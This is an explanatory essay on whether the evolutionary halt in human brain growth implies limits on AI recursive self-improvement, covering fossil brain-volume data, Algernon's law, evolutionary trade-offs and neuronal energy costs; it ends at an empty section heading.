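# What the evolutionary limits on brain size suggest about the difficulty of recursive self-improvement

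## What is the argument from brain evolution to self-improving AI?

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Most of that difference arose over the past three million years among the hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees, and the growth then stopped. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this as evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research better. If natural selection could enlarge brains only so far, even over millions of years, then perhaps intelligence gets harder to increase as it grows, and an AI system designing its successors would face the same difficulty. Other writers reply that food, childbirth and slow nerve fibres limited brain size, and that software has none of these problems.

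The dispute bears on how fast AI could change. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last. This requires each gain to speed up the search for the next one by more than the search gets harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) lists hominid evolution among the phenomena that people have cited as evidence on this point, along with Moore's law (the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the playing strength of chess programs. Brain evolution is probably the hardest of these to interpret, because nobody ever tested the intelligence of an extinct hominin and natural selection does not act on intelligence directly.

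### How brains get bigger

An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, compared with about 420 for a chimpanzee's. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on human enhancement, the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) write that the brain makes up 2 percent of body mass and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. In newborns, it uses 60 percent.

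Brain size is only loosely related to cognitive ability. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between the two across individual people, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of their chapter, gives about 0.4. Squaring these correlations shows that size is associated with between 11 and 16 percent of the variation in ability. That leaves a good deal of room for brains to get better without getting bigger, so ability need not stop increasing when size does.

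Natural selection changes brains in small steps. Children differ a little from their parents because genes mutate and each child receives a new mix of its parents' genes. A genetic variant becomes more common if its carriers leave more surviving offspring than their neighbours, and rarer if they leave fewer. Because this process involves no planning, a change that would help only in combination with another that has not yet appeared has to survive on its own effects in the meantime.

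This process increases fitness, meaning expected success in passing on genes. Fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual is likely to have over a lifetime, though Bostrom and Sandberg point out that biologists sometimes also have to count effects on relatives, who carry many of the same genes.

Two links therefore connect a bigger brain to more offspring. The cognitive return is the extra mental ability gained from a given addition to a brain (or, later on, to an AI system). The fitness return is the extra reproductive success gained from a given addition to mental ability. Against their product stands whatever the addition costs in food, risk and time:

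net change in fitness = (cognitive return × fitness return) − cost

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten extra cubic centimetres of brain reduce a hominin's expected offspring by 1 percent, but also add two points on some scale of ability, each of which raises expected offspring by 0.6 percent. The gain of 1.2 percent exceeds the loss, so larger brains spread. Three different changes could stop this growth. The same tissue might come to add only one point of ability, for a gain of 0.6 percent. It might still add two points, but each point might now raise expected offspring by only 0.4 percent. Or the gain might stay at 1.2 percent while the loss rises to 1.3 percent. The skulls would look alike in all three cases, but only the first would mean that intelligence itself had become harder to add, which is the possibility that should worry anyone who expects an intelligence explosion.

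### The pessimistic inference and its critics

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Greater intelligence helped hominins to survive and have children.
2. Natural selection acted on intelligence strongly enough, and for long enough, to find the improvements within reach.
3. Brains nonetheless stopped growing.
4. So further gains in intelligence must be hard to find or costly to keep.
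5. Whatever made them hard or costly for brains will do the same for AI systems.

A similar argument appears in debates about drugs and other means of raising human intelligence. Its proponents reason that because better thinking is an advantage, evolution has already optimised for it. Simple changes to brain chemistry are therefore unlikely to help, and research on them has poor prospects. Brauner (2019) rejects this argument in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*. In a magazine essay, *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles uses evolutionary biology to argue that intelligence in general has a limit, and he also discusses advanced AI.

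The phrase "hard to find or costly to keep" covers two different situations. If better designs for a mind are scarce, any designer will have trouble finding them, whether human, natural or artificial. But if they are plentiful and just take a lot of resources to run, a designer with more resources can use them. The pessimistic conclusion about AI follows much more readily from scarcity, and we can't tell which situation holds from the end of brain growth alone.

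Critics reject different steps of the argument. Some doubt that more intelligence was much use. The blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) points out that people 100,000 years ago had much the same capabilities as people today, and that the biological basis of IQ should have improved more since then if IQ is so useful. It suggests that language and complex societies may have done more for humanity. Pessimists, however, take the same lack of improvement as evidence that intelligence is difficult to improve. Low usefulness also cannot be the full explanation, because an organ that burns a fifth of the body's energy would hardly have tripled in size if the abilities it supplied had brought no advantage. The defensible version of the doubt is that the fitness return on intelligence was once high and later fell.

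Others doubt that natural selection is a powerful search. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky describes it as slower and less efficient than human thought, as one would expect of a process much simpler than a brain. It is inefficient partly because genes interact. For example, one mutation might enlarge a region of the brain and another might improve that region's blood supply. Enlargement without extra blood starves the tissue, and extra blood without enlargement wastes energy, so each mutation alone lowers fitness and tends to disappear, even though the pair would raise it. A population in this position is at a local optimum, where every single mutation lowers fitness although some combinations would raise it. The pessimist's premise is that selection found what was within reach, and the usual defence is that real genomes offer many routes to any given effect, only one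 of which has to work over millions of years. Nobody knows how often that is true for intelligence, so the degree to which the premise holds is uncertain.

The claim that brains stopped growing rests on fossils, so someone who interprets the fossils differently will reject the argument at that point. But the most common objection among people who write about AI grants that selection enlarged brains until the drawbacks matched the benefits, and denies that the same drawbacks apply to a machine. Judging that objection requires a way to assess why a particular improvement never evolved, and whether the reason still applies when something other than evolution is making the improvement.

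### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as an intervention that improves some part of the human organism beyond its normal healthy state, or adds a new capacity, whether or not the result is desirable on balance. They ask of any proposed enhancement why, if it would be an improvement, it has not already evolved. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to an extremely good engineer, then look for places where the comparison fails, because a much less skilled engineer might do better there. They find three kinds of answer to the challenge.

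They use the brain to illustrate the answer that trade-offs have changed. Our ancestors were hunter-gatherers who were often short of food. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together consume 70 percent of the energy a resting body uses, so a hominin with a larger brain had to shrink something else or spend more time looking for food. The birth canal, which upright walking keeps narrow, limited the size of a newborn's head. Growing more of the brain after birth would have eased both problems, but a longer period of immaturity was far more dangerous then than now. Today many people have plenty of food, and obstetricians can deliver a child by caesarean section. An intervention that slightly increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, therefore passes the challenge, because we can see why it would have been harmful then and why it might be beneficial now.

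Not every enhancement passes the challenge. Drugs such as modafinil let people sleep less, and if sleep only saved energy, sleeping less would be worthwhile now that food is plentiful. But sleep has other functions that researchers understand poorly, and we can't claim that the reason for a trait no longer applies without knowing what the reason was. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore advise caution.

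The second answer is value discordance, meaning that selection raises fitness, while people care about other things. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the enhancer to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can convert a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. For intelligence, the web essay *What is Algernon's Law?* takes the negative correlation between IQ and fertility to settle the point. That is somewhat hasty, since a correlation in modern societies reveals little about life on the savannah. But it does show that people with greater mental ability don't always have more children, which is enough to support this answer.

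The third answer is evolutionary restrictions, which Bostrom and colleagues later renamed evolutionary incapacity. Engineers have tools and materials that selection lacked, and they can work backwards from a goal. Both Brauner and *What is Algernon's Law?* cite iodine as an example. Adding a little to salt greatly improves health where diets lack it, and no mutation could have done the same, because a body cannot make a chemical element. Iodine is a limited counterexample to pessimism, since it repairs a deficiency and does not lift a healthy brain above its normal range. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn against using this answer too freely, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what the best laboratories cannot.

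The challenge was about enhancing humans, and extending it to AI requires some adjustment. It has force because a very long process tuned the human body, so a careless change is likely to spoil something. An AI system has no such history, so it makes no sense to ask why a language model has not already evolved to be better. We can instead ask why brain evolution stopped where it did, and whether whatever stopped it would also stop an engineer who is not building a brain.

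The three answers apply fairly well to that question. A data centre gets its energy from a power grid rather than by foraging. Developers can select directly for ability at mathematics or programming, even if that ability would not lead to more descendants. They can also change many parts of a system at once and discard the intermediate versions that fail. Power still costs money, though, and a company that withdraws a capable model because it is too expensive to run is applying a test similar to fitness. Bostrom and colleagues remark that the assumption that people can outdo evolution becomes more reasonable as technology advances, which suggests that the challenge should weigh less against later AI systems than against earlier ones.

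### Algernon's law

More than a decade before Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter, Yudkowsky (1996) put the same idea more bluntly in *Algernon's Law*, which proposes that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. Yudkowsky reasons that the brain expanded recently and fast, so its mechanisms should not yet be so entangled that they block further change. If a single easy mutation could still greatly increase intelligence, it would therefore have spread by now, unless it did some other harm.

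Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a mailing-list post about drugs meant to sharpen thinking, distinguishes three kinds of harm an enhancement might do. First, the enhanced person might suffer socially or lose interest in reproduction. Second, the enhancement might run into a biological limit, such as the width of the hips or the supply of energy. For example, a drug might double the speed of neurons but multiply their energy use by eight, a problem modern medicine could perhaps handle. Third, the enhancement might strengthen one mental ability by depriving another of resources. Yudkowsky regarded this third kind of harm as the law's main point.

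The post supports this with some arithmetic. If an ability works by searching a tree of possibilities with two branches at every step, searching ten steps deep means covering about a thousand end points (2^10, or 1,024). Doubling the neurons available extends the search to step eleven, which is 10 percent deeper. If those extra neurons came from some other ability, that ability would be lost entirely in exchange for one more step.

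This argument concerns the cognitive return and does not depend on biology. The same arithmetic applies to a chess program that searches a tree of moves. But the argument assumes that the method of search stays fixed. If a better method discarded enough bad options to reduce the average from two branches per step to one and a half, a search with the original thousand end points would extend about seventeen steps. Recursive self-improvement could involve both adding resources to a fixed method and finding a better method, and poor returns on the first do not imply poor returns on the second.

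The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned the law into a practical test for claims about enhancement, called the Algernon argument. A claim that a simple change gives a large benefit without reducing fitness is too good to be true. The claim becomes believable if the benefit is small, if the change is too complicated for selection to have produced, or if it reduces fitness in a way that modern people do not mind. For example, a drug that makes its users burn more calories would have endangered a forager but is no great burden to an office worker.

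The law covers only simple changes that evolution could have reached through one mutation or a short series of mutations, each at least tolerable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *intelligence is highly beneficial in any environment* objects that the same reasoning would rule out cars, penicillin and writing, all of which improve on evolved capabilities. But the law doesn't apply to cars, because no such series of mutations leads to one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this limit from the start, and called the law a tool for people planning enhancements, comparable to Murphy's law in engineering. His essay notes that designers can combine changes that are harmful individually but beneficial together, which selection would need eons to put in place.

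Something like Algernon's law may hold for AI, but for a different reason. If one easy change to the standard way of training models produced an enormous gain with no drawback, some laboratory would probably have adopted it. The strength of that presumption depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched, and they have searched for decades, while selection acted on hominin brains for millions of years. Automated research would also widen the search as it progressed. A researcher who proposes an easy improvement to an AI system therefore has less reason to expect a hidden drawback than someone who proposes an easy improvement to the brain.

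### Trade-offs within the mind

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig examined such costs in practice. According to Scientific American's account of their work, people with unusually large working memories, which hold information such as a telephone number while one dials it, may fail to hear their own name in the chatter of a party. They may also forget the number if someone hurries them into another room. Drugs that improve focus mostly help people with attention deficits. People with ordinary or better attention may get little from them, or may become absorbed in something other than the work they sat down to do.

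Hills and Hertwig distinguish trade-offs within a task from trade-offs between abilities. Within a task, persistence helps up to a point and then hurts, because time spent on a failing approach can't be spent on a better one. Trade-offs between abilities arise when they compete for a scarce resource. Suppose a fixed quantity of brain tissue R serves two abilities, with x going to one and R − x to the other, and each ability has diminishing returns. Total performance f(x) + g(R − x) is greatest when a little more tissue would improve either ability equally. Near that point, a small shift of tissue barely lowers total performance, but doubling the shift roughly quadruples the loss. This is one reason to expect that modest tinkering will be harmless and that any large enhancement obtained purely by reallocation will substantially reduce total performance.

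Hills told Scientific American that the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over recent decades, came mainly from gains in the lower half of the distribution, and that smarter people did not appear to be getting smarter. The article concludes that many people are already close to their best. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also appear if better schooling and nutrition had mostly removed disadvantages. Besides, a rise over a few decades is too fast to reveal much about what genetic change or engineering could do.

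The algebra does not depend on the scarce resource being brain tissue. An AI developer with a fixed budget of compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system) also has to divide it among abilities. But unlike a brain, the developer can increase the budget, or run two copies of a model side by side, with one set to persist with a problem and the other to abandon it quickly. A trade-off that applies to brains can therefore also apply to machines but limit them much less.

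Each proposed limit on the brain can be classified in one of three ways. A limit *carries over* if its explanation still works without any reference to bodies, genes or reproduction, so that an AI system would face the limit for the same reason a brain does. It *carries over in altered form* if an AI system faces the same general kind of constraint, but the constraint involves a different resource, operates at a different scale or has remedies that evolution did not have. It is *specific to biology* if its explanation depends on something an AI system lacks, as the limit set by the width of the birth canal does.

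## Did natural selection stop enlarging the human brain?

The claim that brains stopped growing rests mainly on measurements of skulls. Brain tissue soon decays, so researchers estimate the brain sizes of extinct hominins from endocranial volume, the volume inside the braincase. They can fill a skull with seeds or lead shot, lower a cast of its interior into water, or compute the volume from a scan. The result is slightly larger than the brain, because fluid and membranes fill some of the space. Different methods can also give different volumes for the same skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) mentions a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 cubic centimetres (cm³) in water and 959 cm³ on a scan.

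### Brain size in the fossil record

The oldest skull in that survey belonged to *Sahelanthropus*, a probable hominin that lived in Chad about seven million years ago. Its brain volume was 360 to 370 cm³, somewhat less than a chimpanzee's. More than three million years later, the australopiths, who walked upright, still had brains close to an ape's in size, mostly averaging between 420 and 510 cm³. Most of the growth came afterwards, in the genus *Homo*, which includes living people.

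| Species or group | Approximate age | Mean volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million years | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years | 1,227 | 6 |
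| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years | 512 | 2 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 years | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 years | 426 | 1 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late ice age | before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Many of these averages come from a handful of skulls, and the growth was uneven. In Java, *H. erectus* skulls average 917 cm³ at a site more than a million years old, 986 cm³ at a site roughly half that age, and 1,148 cm³ at one about 110,000 years old. East African skulls from between two million and 900,000 years ago show no such trend. Still, brains grew separately in at least three lineages: *H. erectus* in Asia, the Neanderthals in Europe and the ancestors of *H. sapiens* in Africa. So whatever favoured larger brains was not limited to one place or climate.

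*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) fitted straight-line segments to data from 193 skulls without using information about species. The pace of growth changed about 2.1 million years ago and again about 113,000 years ago, though the later date has a standard error of 64,000 years.

A larger brain was not an advantage everywhere. *H. naledi* in southern Africa and *H. floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores had brains about the size of an australopith's, long after larger-brained hominins had spread across the Old World. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *H. floresiensis* as about a metre tall and able to make sophisticated tools, which is another reason not to equate brain size with ability. Tattersall and colleagues think that both lineages kept the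 small brains of their ancestors, and would remove them from *Homo*. But *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* uses the teeth to argue that *H. floresiensis* descended from Javanese *H. erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large. If that is right, a hominin lineage lost about half its brain volume and survived for a very long time afterwards.

### Did growth slow down before it ended?

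In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that later species gained brain volume faster than earlier ones. (Encephalization is growth of the brain relative to the body.) If brain tissue had gradually become less worthwhile, the gains might have slowed instead. They collected endocranial volumes for 285 hominins, from about seven million years ago to the end of the Pleistocene, about 12,000 years ago.

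Much of the other information Püschel and colleagues needed was uncertain. For example, 184 of the 285 individuals had no estimate of body mass. They therefore built 1,000 versions of the dataset. In each one they drew every skull's age at random from its plausible range, did the same for missing body masses, and assigned each disputed skull to one of the species experts had proposed for it. They paired these datasets with 1,000 possible family trees.

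Their model separates differences between species from differences within them. Leaving out some detail, it is:

log(volume) = a + b × (average age of the species) + w × (age of the skull relative to that average) + body mass + shared ancestry

The coefficient b measures whether later species had larger brains than earlier species, while w measures whether later members of a species had larger brains than earlier members. Only w differed reliably from zero. *H. sapiens* did have a larger brain than *H. habilis*, but growth within species, together with differences in body mass between species, was enough to account for the overall rise.

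Brain size also increased faster within more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' rate of increase and how recently it lived was 0.74. The results hardly changed across 24 variants of the model, in which Püschel and colleagues merged species, removed doubtful skulls or checked whether *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* followed a different trend.

Tattersall and colleagues, by contrast, hold that most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of new species, and that outside Java there is little sign of growth within a species. Even the Javanese trend weakens if the youngest skulls belong to a separate species. The disagreement is therefore partly about classification, since splitting one species into two can turn growth within a species into growth between species. Random relabelling accounts for disputes over known species but not for unrecognised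 ones, and Tattersall and colleagues think there are several.

### Was it selection at all?

In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) tested whether steady selection for larger brains explains the changes in hominin skulls better than other processes do. They studied 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls in eight groups: early *Homo*, *H. erectus*, *H. heidelbergensis*, early and late Neanderthals, and early, late ice-age and recent *H. sapiens*. Their method needs a single line of descent, so they analysed the six groups leading to living people separately from the five leading to late Neanderthals.

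Hubbe and Harvati used the positions of 21 landmarks on each braincase. They scaled the skulls to a common size, analysing overall size separately, and extracted the main axes along which shape varied. In the *H. sapiens* line, the first axis runs from low, narrow braincases to high, broad ones and accounts for 27.5 percent of the variation in shape. Skulls moved along this axis fairly steadily over time.

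They then fitted six models to each measurement. Among the processes modeled, neutral drift is change that results from chance differences in which genetic variants get passed on, and stabilizing selection is selection against both extremes, which keeps a trait near its current value. The last two columns give each model's Akaike weight in the *H. sapiens* line, which is its share of the total support after a penalty for complexity.

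| Model | What it represents | Main shape axis | Skull size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General random walk | gradual directional selection | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Unbiased random walk | neutral drift | 0.961 | 0.163 |
| Stasis | stabilizing selection | 0.003 | 0.835 |
| Strict stasis | strong stabilizing selection | 0 | 0 |
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | selection towards an optimum | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | a rapid shift between stable periods | 0 | 0 |

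Drift thus has about 27 times as much support as gradual directional selection on the main shape axis. In the Neanderthal line, drift was also the best-supported model on that axis, with a weight of 0.931, while strict stasis was the best-supported model for size, with a weight of 0.883. Hubbe and Harvati conclude that gradual directional selection played a limited role. They suggest that brains grew when constraints on them were relaxed, for example when cooking and meat made more energy available.

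Much of the 27-to-1 margin comes from the deduction for complexity. Hubbe and Harvati report that on the axes showing a trend, directional selection actually fitted better before the deduction. The weights match a version of the Akaike criterion meant for small samples:

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here L is the probability of the data under the model, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, n is the number of groups, and a lower score is better. Directional selection has three adjustable quantities and drift has two. With six groups, the terms involving k add 18 points to the score for directional selection and 8 to the score for drift, a difference of 10. Without the small-sample term, the difference would be only 2. Recalculating from the published weights without that term would put directional selection ahead by about two to one.

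The correction is reasonable, since random changes can easily look like a trend when there are only six points. But it means the result shows only that six group averages are too few to establish gradual directional selection, not that such selection didn't happen.

In the Neanderthal line, support moved to the two most complex models when Hubbe and Harvati removed early *Homo* or merged the two Neanderthal groups. This shift is probably an artefact of the same formula. Either change leaves four groups, so for a model with four adjustable quantities, n − k − 1 is −1 and the final term becomes a large bonus instead of a penalty.

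Hubbe and Harvati also had to use skull shape and size as stand-ins for brain size. Their landmarks lie on the outside of the skull, where brow ridges and other bony structures affect them. In their data, the braincase is largest in *H. heidelbergensis* and smaller in later *H. sapiens*, but average endocranial volume rose from 1,227 to 1,499 cm³. Their early *Homo* group consists of just two skulls. A random walk does not rule out selection, because selection that often changed direction would produce much the same pattern.

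So the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Püschel and colleagues also reject a single, constant pressure towards larger brains throughout hominin evolution. They measured change within species, which mostly disappears when each group is reduced to one average. They showed that brain volume rose but did not test whether drift could have raised it. The studies still differ in interpretation, as Püschel and colleagues infer selection that varied in strength from species to species, while Hubbe and Harvati emphasise constraint and chance. Neither study supports the idea that selection steadily favoured larger brains for three million years until no improvements were left.

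### Brain growth as a by-product

Selection might also have enlarged the brain while acting on another trait. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models this mathematically. Each female in the model divides her energy among her brain, her ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) and the rest of her body. Brain tissue lets her learn skills, which let her obtain more energy. Her fertility is proportional to her follicle count, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed.

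Selection in the model therefore acts directly only on follicles. Brain size changes according to a sum over all ages:

change in brain size ∝ sum of (genetic covariance between brain size and follicle count at that age) × (selection on follicle count at that age)

If genes that build a larger brain do not also tend to produce more follicles later in life, the covariance between the two traits is zero and the brain does not evolve. The covariance becomes positive when food is difficult to get and the returns on learning diminish only weakly, as they might where people can keep learning from an accumulated culture. The adult brain then evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, close to the real figure for women. It stops getting larger when no genetic variation is left that would raise the follicle count further, even though selection for more follicles continues.

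The model has no direct selection on the brain because of its assumptions. Survival is fixed, so a larger brain cannot help a female avoid predators, but it can help her gather more food and so have more children. González-Forero notes that total selection, which includes such indirect effects, initially favours larger brains. The more useful lesson is that a trait can stop changing because no available genetic variant would improve on it, even if it has not reached an ideal value.

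*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model with fossils. The model's path to *H. sapiens* fits fairly well and even includes a small late decrease of about 20 grams. But its Neanderthals reach their final brain size far too early, and brain size in its *H. habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come from measurements, and the researchers set ten others to make the outcome resemble real brains and bodies. González-Forero states that the model illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but does not establish why it did.

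### Have brains shrunk?

The late ice-age skulls in the first table average 1,499 cm³ and the recent ones 1,330, a fall of 11 percent. The comparison is rough because the older skulls come disproportionately from Europe, where volumes are still relatively large. *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) avoids this bias by comparing older and younger skulls from the same region. In Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia, volume fell by 100 to 150 cm³ over the past 10,000 years. In the European data, which are the best, 1,017 men's skulls from the Neolithic and the Copper Age average 1,496 cm³, and men's skulls from after the Middle Ages average 1,391.

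Smaller bodies do not explain the decline. Hawks calculated that each kilogram lost should reduce endocranial volume by 4.3 cm³, and body mass fell by less than 5 kilograms, which accounts for about 22 cm³. European men also stayed about the same height for most of the period. Chance is an unlikely cause because the populations were large and growing. Hawks concluded that selection had favoured smaller brains, or a trait closely linked to them, perhaps because early farmers ate poorly. The evidence is weaker outside Europe. The older southern African sample contains only 12 skulls, and a long series from ancient Nubia shows no clear decline.

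In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the shrinkage to about 3,000 years ago and linked it to the rise of complex societies, drawing a comparison with ants. Villmoare and Grabowski reassessed the data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (2022) and disagreed. According to UNLV, Villmoare's university, more than half of the 987 skulls in the dataset came from the past 100 years. Only 23 came from the relevant period, and those were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. In Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, the researchers also report that they could not identify a reduction over any period since our species began. DeSilva's group has since reaffirmed the decline.

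The criticism of the date is convincing. Endocranial volume in Weber's Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* has a standard deviation of about 155 cm³, so an average of 23 skulls has a standard error of about 32 cm³. That sample is too small to date a gradual fall of 100 cm³ to a particular millennium. But failing to find a reduction in sparse data pooled from many regions does not show that there was none, and it is only weak evidence against the European series. Brains probably shrank in Europe, but it is uncertain whether they shrank worldwide.

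### Selection on ability after brains stopped growing

Researchers can use ancient DNA to look for selection on mental ability separately from brain size. Geneticists compute polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with a trait in living people. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern ones. For each variant, they tested whether when people lived helped predict its frequency, after accounting for how closely everyone was related. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome.

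The genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. The genetic score for brain volume showed no significant change. Taken at face value, these results mean that variants now associated with higher test scores became more common while brains did not grow.

The result for brain volume fits poorly with Hawks's attribution of smaller skulls to genetic change. Either poor nutrition or another environmental factor contributed more to the shrinkage than Hawks allowed, or the brain-volume score is too weak to detect the selection.

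One good reason not to take the test-score result at face value is that migration changes polygenic scores even without selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, for example, attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry, not selection for height. Akbari and colleagues' score for height appeared to change dramatically over time, but the change vanished when they corrected for ancestry. The score for years of schooling, a trait related to test scores, kept its upward trend when they recalculated it with data from East Asia and, more weakly, with data from comparisons within families.

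A harder problem is that studies of intelligence measure performance in a Western education system, as *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* warns. Nobody took tests or went to school for most of the past 10,000 years, and Akbari and colleagues say they could not determine which trait selection was favouring. The trait may not have been mental. Many of the variants that raise the scores for test performance and schooling also lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have made them more common.

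*Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* uses variants that explain about 5.2 percent of the variation in intelligence, so a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a score based on them predicts a rise of only about 0.17 standard deviations in test performance (0.74 × √0.052). That is two to three IQ points, even if the variants had the same effects then as now. The paper also leaves out Neanderthals and Denisovans (another extinct group), because scores derived from living people are probably meaningless for populations that separated so long ago. Such scores therefore can't show whether ability rose along with brain size during the main period of growth.

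It is also unclear how far the findings apply outside West Eurasia. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found 31 signals of selection among 7,244 people from five regions. Their sample was smaller and their methods were different, which could explain much of the gap between 31 and 479.

### What "stopped" can safely mean

Average endocranial volume has not risen above its late ice-age level in roughly the past 30,000 years, and in some regions it has probably fallen. That is a short time in brain evolution. Hawks estimates that volume had earlier grown by about 70 cm³ per 100,000 years, from 800,000 years ago onwards. At that rate, 30,000 years would add 21 cm³, less than a quarter of the difference between the two measurements of the Ngawi skull. Without the later decline, it would be very difficult to tell whether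 growth had stopped.

Older skulls suggest that brain enlargement may have stopped earlier. Two from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, had brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 cm³, more than the average today. But two skulls are weak evidence, and Püschel and colleagues found that brain volume was still rising within *H. sapiens* during the Pleistocene.

The halt also does not show that human brains had reached their maximum possible size. One of the late ice-age skulls held 1,775 cm³, a third more than today's average. If people with such large brains had consistently raised more children, and if the difference in brain size was partly genetic, the average should have risen. Most likely, it stayed steady or fell because extra brain tissue brought no net gain in fitness. This could have happened because extra tissue improved cognition less than before, because better cognition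 increased fitness less, or because larger brains had greater drawbacks.

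## Does the cost of energy limit brains and AI alike?

The most obvious drawback of a larger brain is that it needs more food. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) puts the share at 8 to 10 percent in other primates and 3 to 5 percent in most other mammals. Weight for weight, brain tissue uses more than 22 times as much energy as muscle, according to Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution*. AI systems also use a great deal of energy, so this limit looks more likely than most to apply to them too.

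### Why neurons are expensive

A neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside. To send a signal, it opens channels that briefly let these ions flow across, which produces an electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike. When the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter that opens more channels in the receiving neuron. Molecular pumps then push the ions back, powered by ATP, a molecule that cells make from glucose and use as fuel. Even a neuron that isn't firing has to keep pumping, because ions leak through its membrane.

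*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) breaks down how the brain uses energy. In grey matter, the tissue made mostly of cell bodies and local connections, transmission at synapses takes 49 percent of the energy, spikes take 9 percent and keeping silent membranes charged takes 20 percent. White matter, made mostly of long-distance fibres, uses only 18 percent of its energy for signalling. Concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 percent. A brain therefore needs nearly as much energy at rest, and a hominin could not have saved much food by thinking less.

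Most of the energy the brain uses for signalling goes to sending information between neurons. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, distinguished computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, from communication, in which it sends the result to other neurons. They estimated that long-distance communication uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. In the version they published in 2021, they lowered the estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The ratio depends on how the energy use is calculated, but communication uses far more than computation in both versions.

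Energy also restricts how much a brain can do with the neurons it has. One spike in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses roughly 2.2 billion molecules of ATP. The energy available for spikes is enough for each neuron to fire about once every six seconds on average, so most cortical neurons must be silent most of the time.

The brain stores almost no fuel. Jamadar and colleagues note that even a brief interruption in its glucose supply can cause seizures, unconsciousness and the death of neurons. A hungry animal can burn fat or lose muscle, but it can't shrink its brain to save energy. Longman, Stock and Wells (2017), in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, cite evidence that starving people keep their brain mass, and that the brains of undernourished foetuses continue to grow while other organs fall behind.

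Longman and colleagues also looked for this priority in healthy adults. They had 62 student rowers row as hard as they could for three minutes, memorise a list of words for three minutes, and then do both at once. Doing both reduced average power from 390 to 340 watts and average recall from 29 words to 26. Power fell more (12.6 percent) than recall (9.7 percent), which Longman and colleagues take as support for the idea that the brain gets fuel first. This is weak evidence, because the difference was only just statistically significant, percentage drops in power and word count are not obviously comparable, and divided attention could explain both declines. The evidence from starvation is more convincing. It implies that a hominin needed enough food for its brain even in the worst weeks of the year, not just on average.

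### The price of a larger brain

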